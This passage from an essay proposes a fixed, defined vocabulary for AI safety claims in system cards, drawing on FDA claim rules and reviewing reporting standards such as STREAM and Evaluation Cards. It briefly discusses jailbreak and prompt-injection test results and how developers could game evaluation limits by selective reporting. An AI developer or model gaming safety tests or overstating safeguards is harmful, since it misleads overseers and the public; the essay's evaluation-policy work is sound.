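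Guide 51 is advice to committees and does not bind advertisers or shops. No study appears to have measured whether it has changed how standards are written or how buyers understand them. Its approach still has an advantage over a scale of defined words, because readers can understand "slip-resistant" without looking up a definition.

### Claims that turn a food into a drug

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a drug if its seller intends it for the "diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". The FDA infers this intent partly from the product's label and advertising, so writing "mitigates heart disease" on a cereal box can legally make the cereal an unapproved drug.

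The main categories for foods and supplements are:

| Claim | Legal category | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigates heart disease" or "prevents heart disease" | Drug claim | FDA approval, which normally requires controlled trials |
| "May reduce the risk of heart disease" | Health claim | Significant agreement among scientists, or weaker evidence with a disclaimer |
| "Supports heart health" | Structure or function claim | Its own evidence that the claim is true, without prior FDA approval |

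This law groups "mitigate" with "cure" and separates both from "reduce the risk", although "mitigate" and "reduce the risk" mean nearly the same in ordinary English. It roughly distinguishes doing something about a disease a person has from lowering the chance of getting one. A federal appeals court relied on this distinction in 2004, when it upheld the FDA's refusal to let a supplement maker claim that saw palmetto relieved the symptoms of an enlarged prostate.

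The FDA also requires specific hedge words. A food label that makes a claim about saturated fat and heart disease must say that a diet low in saturated fat "may" or "might" reduce the risk. The rule keeps food makers from promising a result, whereas in most of the documents described so far, writers add "may" to protect themselves.

A seller can break the rules by making the wrong type of claim, even if the claim includes a precise number. In 2009 the FDA warned General Mills for claiming on Cheerios boxes that customers could lower their cholesterol by 4% in six weeks. The agency said this made the cereal a drug, because the claim was about treating high cholesterol. General Mills could still use an approved claim about soluble fibre and the risk of heart disease.

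Avoiding the listed verbs isn't enough either, because the FDA looks at what a claim implies. It objects to "lowers cholesterol" on a supplement but accepts wording about maintaining cholesterol already in the normal range. Supplement sellers must also print a disclaimer that the product is not intended to "diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". The disclaimer leaves out "mitigate", although the law also forbids claims to mitigate disease.

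The FDA can enforce this system by having products seized and asking a court to stop their sale. Its weakness is that shoppers don't know the categories. In the fish oil experiment, a structure or function claim persuaded people about as much as a health claim, so a company can choose the wording that requires less evidence without losing much persuasiveness.

### What made the schemes succeed or fail

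These vocabularies differ in so many ways that nobody can say for certain why one worked and another failed. The exception is printing numbers beside the words, which researchers have tested in randomized experiments. The numbers moved readers of climate reports closer to the intended meaning, and percentages conveyed the risk of side effects much better than words did. Numbers beside the words also help readers who would never look up a definition in a table at the back of a report.

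A separate key can still work when readers have a reason to learn it. A programmer who uses RFC 2119 every week will soon memorize its definitions, but a patient may read a medicine leaflet once, while ill and worried. Officials who regularly receive intelligence reports could learn seven phrases, but many also read reports from allies who define the phrases differently.

Training and enforcement are aimed at writers. The DIA's percentages fell out of use after their senior supporters left, despite the agency's courses, and a CIA analyst who took one of the courses found no support at the office for using what it taught. ICD 203 requires annual training, so the training depends less on who is in charge. But the directive's confidence levels show that training is of limited use if the organisation hasn't agreed on what the words mean.

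Enforcement can make writers choose the right word without making readers understand it. A shopper may still infer that a product prevents a disease after the FDA has stopped the company from writing "prevents". Enforcement also gives writers a reason to use words outside the list, so the list has to cover implied claims as well as particular verbs. Kent faced a milder version of this problem when officials kept adding phrases such as "we estimate" and "we doubt", which then each needed a place in the table.

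Defining probability terms numerically doesn't clarify a vague description of the event. Budescu and colleagues give the example of an IPCC statement that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents is very unlikely this century. Two readers could agree that "very unlikely" means under 10% and still disagree about what the IPCC had predicted, because one counts a 25% slowdown as large and the other doesn't.

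## A fixed vocabulary for AI safety claims

AI developers have no counterpart to the climate panel's likelihood scale or the internet engineers' MUST and SHOULD. Several groups have proposed standards for reporting tests or for linking claims to evidence, but these standards all let writers choose their own verbs.

### Existing proposals

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and one point for meeting a fuller version.

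Several criteria would require developers to report information that safety verbs leave out. A developer would have to state which safeguards were on during the test and whether testers tried to get around them. It would also have to give an uncertainty interval, compare the model with human experts or explain why it can't, and state what result would have changed its conclusion. In one invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills.

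STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer that fully describes a poor test can get full marks. The first version also leaves out red teaming, in which testers attack a model and its safeguards. A developer could meet every applicable criterion and still write "we mitigated the risk" in the same report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it came out. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. For instance, none gave concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

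In one of their cases, a missing detail could have misled readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the first result could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1, but the test may have been too easy to show a difference.

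*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results, matches different names for the same model or test, and flags missing details. It has separate views for researchers and for policy readers. The software is meant to avoid giving developers another form to fill in, because such forms duplicate work and few people have used them. Across 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

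An Evaluation Card specifies what a score refers to. For example, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark. But a card doesn't limit what a developer may conclude from the score.

Khuu and colleagues traced the claims in the GPT-5 system card to implicit requirements. They adapted a model of argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a claim needs both grounds and a reason why the grounds support it. Their diagrams put a conclusion such as "GPT-5 is fair" at the top, a strategy (testing for bias) below it, and the evidence (a benchmark result) at the bottom.

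When the annotators diagrammed OpenAI's argument about weapons, the part about chemical weapons rested on a single threshold assessment and the safeguards, while the part about biological weapons was also supported by three other strategies. A reader could easily miss this difference because the card discusses the two risks together. However, the diagrams don't specify how good the evidence must be, and the bias result would go in the same box whether GPT-5 had scored well or badly. The annotators even had to supply their own definition of "safeguard".

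*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) comes closest to grading individual sentences. A reviewer scores a claim from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories, and safeguards and residual risk carry the most weight (18 points out of 100). A separate label records how far outsiders can check the evidence. In a trial, OpenAI's promise to publish information about its safety tests for major releases scored 61, with medium confidence. The framework's glossary defines nouns such as "safeguard" and "residual risk", but none of the safety verbs.

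### An illustrative vocabulary

The table below is an illustration of how definitions for the five verbs could work. No organisation has adopted or tested it.

| Verb | Definition | Minimum evidence | What must stand beside the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDRESS | A named safeguard is running | Records of where it runs | The products and users it covers, and "effect not measured" if that is so |
| REDUCE | The safeguard lowers the rate of a stated failure | The same test with and without the safeguard | Both rates, with intervals |
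| MITIGATE | The safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe | The pathway to harm, and a measured change at one step | The step, the change, and an estimate of the residual risk |
| PREVENT | The safeguard keeps the failure rate below a stated limit | Enough trials, including attacks that adapt, to put the 95% upper bound below the limit | The limit and the test conditions |
| ELIMINATE | The failure cannot happen under stated conditions | A reason that doesn't depend on sampling, such as a removed connection, a proof or a check of every case | The conditions, and what would bring the risk back |

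Writers would print the defined verbs in capitals, as internet engineers do. A phrase of intent such as "designed to" would reduce any stronger verb to ADDRESS, so "designed to PREVENT" would mean only ADDRESS.

"Prevent" is the hardest verb to define because it is ambiguous in ordinary English. The table ties it to a stated limit and reserves ELIMINATE for safeguards that never fail. A stricter standard could reserve both verbs for perfect safeguards, but developers would then have no verb for a filter that fails once in 10,000 requests.

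### Three sentences rewritten

In the executive summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. With letters in place of the figures, the sentence could become:

> Fable 5.1's classifiers PREVENT it from helping with the tasks listed below. Outside attackers who could adapt their methods made N separate attempts and succeeded in K of them, so we are 95% confident that fewer than P% of such attempts succeed.

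Anthropic would have to add the list of tasks, the number and kind of attempts, and the limit. It may already have much of this, because it tested the safeguards itself and used outside testers. Anthropic also reports in the summary that it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which is hard to interpret without knowing how many serious attempts people made.

The second sentence concerns training data. OpenAI writes that the data for GPT-6 Astra was "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information". "To reduce" expresses a purpose, so the sentence supports only the weakest verb:

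> We ADDRESS personal information in Astra's training data by running a filter on all of the data. We have not measured the filter's effect.

To use REDUCE, OpenAI would need to check a random sample of documents before and after filtering:

> The filter REDUCED personal information in Astra's training data. In a random sample of N documents, the share containing a phone number, home address or identity number fell from A% to B%.

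Both shares would need uncertainty intervals. Even then, the claim would describe only the data, so a reader concerned about leaks would need a separate test of what the model reveals.

The third sentence is the vaguest. OpenAI writes that it designs its systems to bring benefits to teenagers "while mitigating potential risks" that could affect them more severely than adults. A rewritten version would have to pick one risk at a time:

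> For users we identify as under 18, our protections MITIGATE harm from unsafe answers about eating disorders. Astra gave such answers in A% of test conversations with the protections on and B% with them off. We fail to identify about C% of users under 18. We estimate that D to E teenagers in 100,000 still receive an unsafe answer each month.

OpenAI has published part of this. With protections for teenagers in place, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories tested, including eating disorders. But this result compares two models rather than one model with and without the protections, and the tests are deliberately difficult, so their scores can't be used for the monthly estimate. The third figure matters because the stricter rules apply only when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, so a teenager it mistakes for an adult gets the adult rules.

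Some sentences in the same card would need little rewriting. OpenAI reports that robustness to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in its internal tests, which means successful attacks fell by about 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%. To meet the standard for comparing models, OpenAI would only have to name both models in the sentence and add intervals.

### Objections

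Figures can suggest more precision than anyone has, especially for catastrophes, which nobody can count before and after a safeguard is introduced. The illustrative table therefore withholds the stronger verbs when an effect is unknown. Monitoring with an unknown effect only ADDRESSES the risk, though a developer could still use REDUCE for a step it can count. The weakest verb would often go with the gravest risks, and some readers would conclude that those safeguards do nothing. Printing "effect not measured" beside the verb should make that mistake less likely.

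Developers could also game the limits. A filter that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of getting through a 300-request test with no failures, which is enough to claim a limit of 1%. If the developer runs 20 such tests and publishes only the best one, the chance of a result with no failures rises to about 63%. Registering the test and the limit with an outsider beforehand would make this much harder, and STREAM rewards developers for disclosing whether they did something similar. Testing against unfamiliar attacks also helps. For its fixed set of jailbreak tests on Astra, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

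A developer could instead choose a generous limit. "PREVENTS harmful answers (limit: 30%)" would be true of a filter that lets through a quarter of them, and headlines would leave out the limit. A standard would therefore need to set a maximum limit for PREVENT. Any maximum is somewhat arbitrary, and companies would aim to land just below it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning about safety claims. The company cheated despite precise emissions limits, but those limits let outsiders show that it had broken them.

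Publishing a failure rate seldom helps attackers, but publishing the coverage required for ADDRESS might, because attackers could use a list of products without monitoring to choose targets. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Samadi suggests that a redacted disclosure should still identify the type of claim, the threshold status, the residual-risk judgement and the reason for the redaction. Readers would then have to trust the independent body, but they would know what kind of claim the missing details concerned and why they were left out.

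A defined verb makes a claim easier to disprove, so company lawyers may object to it. A company with weak evidence should worry about this, but if the evidence is good, the figure beside the verb is the best defence against a charge of exaggeration. The definitions would offer less protection, because American consumer law judges overall impressions. A company couldn't excuse a misleading advertisement by pointing to a glossary in its system card.

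The verbs are also hard to translate. The French "prévenir" can mean to prevent something or to warn someone, while "empêcher" means to stop it from happening. German separates "verhindern", which implies success, from "vorbeugen", which means taking precautions. A standard would have to define a suitable verb in each language instead of translating the English word. The figures need no translation, and in the climate experiments they made interpretations more alike across 17 languages.

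The most damaging objection is that readers ignore definitions. People who could open the climate panel's definitions still mostly misread its terms, and readers of a launch post would have even less reason to look anything up. For these readers, the last column of the table puts the figure in the sentence itself. But if readers rely mainly on the figures, the definitions may add little. They would mainly help the writer, since the choice of verb would determine which figure the developer must provide. If a standards body could get developers to accept only one of the two, it should choose the figures.

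### Who could adopt it

If only one company adopted the vocabulary, it would have to write "ADDRESSES" while its competitors went on writing "prevents". Developers could avoid this by adopting it together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. The Forum already publishes reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the first to cover a single type of risk. According to the Forum, every member's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and firms themselves determine which safeguards are "sufficient". A shared definition of "sufficient" would be a natural next step, but the members would be writing rules for their own claims, which gives them a reason to prefer lenient ones.

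Standards bodies have less to gain from leniency. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has released draft practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST (2026) reports that meetings with other governments' AI institutes in December 2025 led to a "preliminary consensus" on such tests. The UK AI Security Institute describes shared practices for making results comparable, including how testers run and score a model. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* tells evaluators to state what a test is for and to document their metrics, data and methods. The figures in the table would depend on this work, which covers how to run and report tests. Standards bodies could define the verbs next.

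Lane, who wrote a NIST report on AI standards, warns in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* that asking for standards will produce many, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted". Lane recommends thinking about adoption first, then measuring whether a standard works and revising it. For a vocabulary, that would mean testing the definitions on readers before finalizing them.

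The EU Code of Practice would put stronger pressure on developers to use common terms. Those that sign it must justify to regulators why they consider a risk acceptable, and the AI Office could ask them to use such terms when they do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how the terms might spread. It is based mainly on the Code, marks which passages come from the Code and which from California's SB 53, and is in the public domain, so any company can copy it.

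The example also leaves much for a fixed vocabulary to define. In an August 2025 version, METR gives one dangerous level of cyber capability a measurable definition, which a model meets if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. But the summary of the November version describes the required safeguards only as "sufficient" and "robust". METR warns that it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

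State law could give a voluntary standard some force. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If NIST or the Frontier Model Forum published a vocabulary, a developer covered by the law would probably have to explain how it approached that vocabulary. It would not have to adopt the definitions, but it would find it awkward to write that it had decided against defining "prevent". In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues name New York's RAISE Act as another law relevant to risk reporting. State attorneys general would benefit from claims they could check. Legislators may still hesitate to fix definitions in a statute when testing methods change every few months.

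Conferences and journals could require papers to use the vocabulary. The NeurIPS conference set a good precedent in 2019 when it introduced a checklist for reproducible research, which has since spread to other machine learning conferences. Researchers would have a strong reason to comply because they need publications. But companies don't need a conference's approval to publish a system card, so the requirement wouldn't cover most of the claims that customers see.

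Outside evaluators could start soonest. SecureBio, which has tested several models before release, already follows published principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators could add a rule that a developer may use a defined verb to describe the evaluators' results only if it also prints the figure. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer could choose a less demanding tester.

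Outsiders can grade a published system card without special access. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three companies' reports using only public text, and sent each company its assessment for comment before publishing. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Evaluation Cards website, invites anyone to report errors and cite a source, and it keeps a record of corrections. A group working in the same way could list the safety verbs in each new system card and mark which ones have the required figure beside them. Developers could improve their marks by publishing the missing numbers or choosing a weaker verb.
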